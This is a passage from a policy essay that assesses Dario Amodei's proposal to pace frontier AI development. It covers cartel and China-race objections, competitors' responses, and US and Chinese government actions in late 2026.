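The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its position by waiting six weeks. But the delay does not appear to have been ruinously expensive. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and investors may have thought that stricter laws would help Anthropic.

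Competitors have not clearly matched it. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a policy of flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Those releases show that Google kept competing for customers, but they are little evidence of whether it slowed the training of later models, which outsiders can't see.

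Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that by staying at the front, Anthropic also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence. Competition for staff may well spread practices that are easy to adopt. It is less likely to spread a long delay, because a company that refuses to copy the delay gains time on its rival.

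### The charges of cartel and surrender

Some critics think pacing serves the companies that propose it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, told readers of Amodei's second essay that regulating the biggest companies would let them write the rules and keep others out. He also objected that Amodei had not said who would control the officials with power to stop an AI project. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, raised the possibility that the September call was a "strategic retreat".

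The suspicion is reasonable because in a safety agreement, as in a cartel, competitors can agree to hold back something that each would profit from supplying. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to consider limited exemptions from competition law so that companies can cooperate on safety. An exemption that covered prices, customers or the release of ordinary products would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

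Other parts of Amodei's proposal count against the charge. He would exempt smaller companies, let individual states impose stricter rules, and leave AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Those terms would burden the incumbents first, but a newcomer would face the same costs once it reached the frontier, and an incumbent could bear them more easily. It therefore matters more who sets the thresholds than whether Amodei is sincere.

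The other common objection is that a slowdown would help China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers that the effect of safety measures on the race is "too small to matter", and could even be positive. This is plausible for testing and reporting, which take little time, but less so for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by every American company would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead. The 60-to-90-day wait, repeated over Häggström's six generations, could use up all of it.

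A delay by Anthropic alone doesn't have this effect, because other American companies can continue. The objection applies to the coordinated slowdown Amodei wants, and he partly agrees with it. He would combine the slowdown with stricter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. But controls that make it safer for the United States to slow down alone also give China more reason to distrust an agreement.

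### What governments did

The voluntary White House accord of September made it easier for companies to cooperate but did not oblige any of them to slow down. A day earlier, several heads of state had published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. He said it was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks of AI alone. He wanted governments to go further by pressing companies to limit RSI immediately and investing in verification hardware, so that the United States and China could eventually make a deal.

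That deal depends on two governments whose public positions differ. On 19 November, President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology he calls superintelligence. *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

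Trump met President Xi Jinping the same day. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on.

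In September, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could help a government respond faster to an accident and make it less likely to mistake one for an attack. It does not require either country to limit its research.

Meanwhile, the United States was trying to slow China's progress. On 16 November, it announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters would need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. The rules took effect on the day the presidents met, and China threatened countermeasures. The rules are much milder than the sabotage in Root's model, but they are also meant to hold a rival back.

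Trump also suggested that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

If Trump means it when he says AI is almost completely good, his estimate of d is low, and he has little reason to accept a limit even if China would keep to it. Xi's words suggest a higher estimate, but China gives up nothing when he says them. Xi could make them more convincing by offering inspectors access to a Chinese data centre, and Trump could test the offer by proposing the same access in return.
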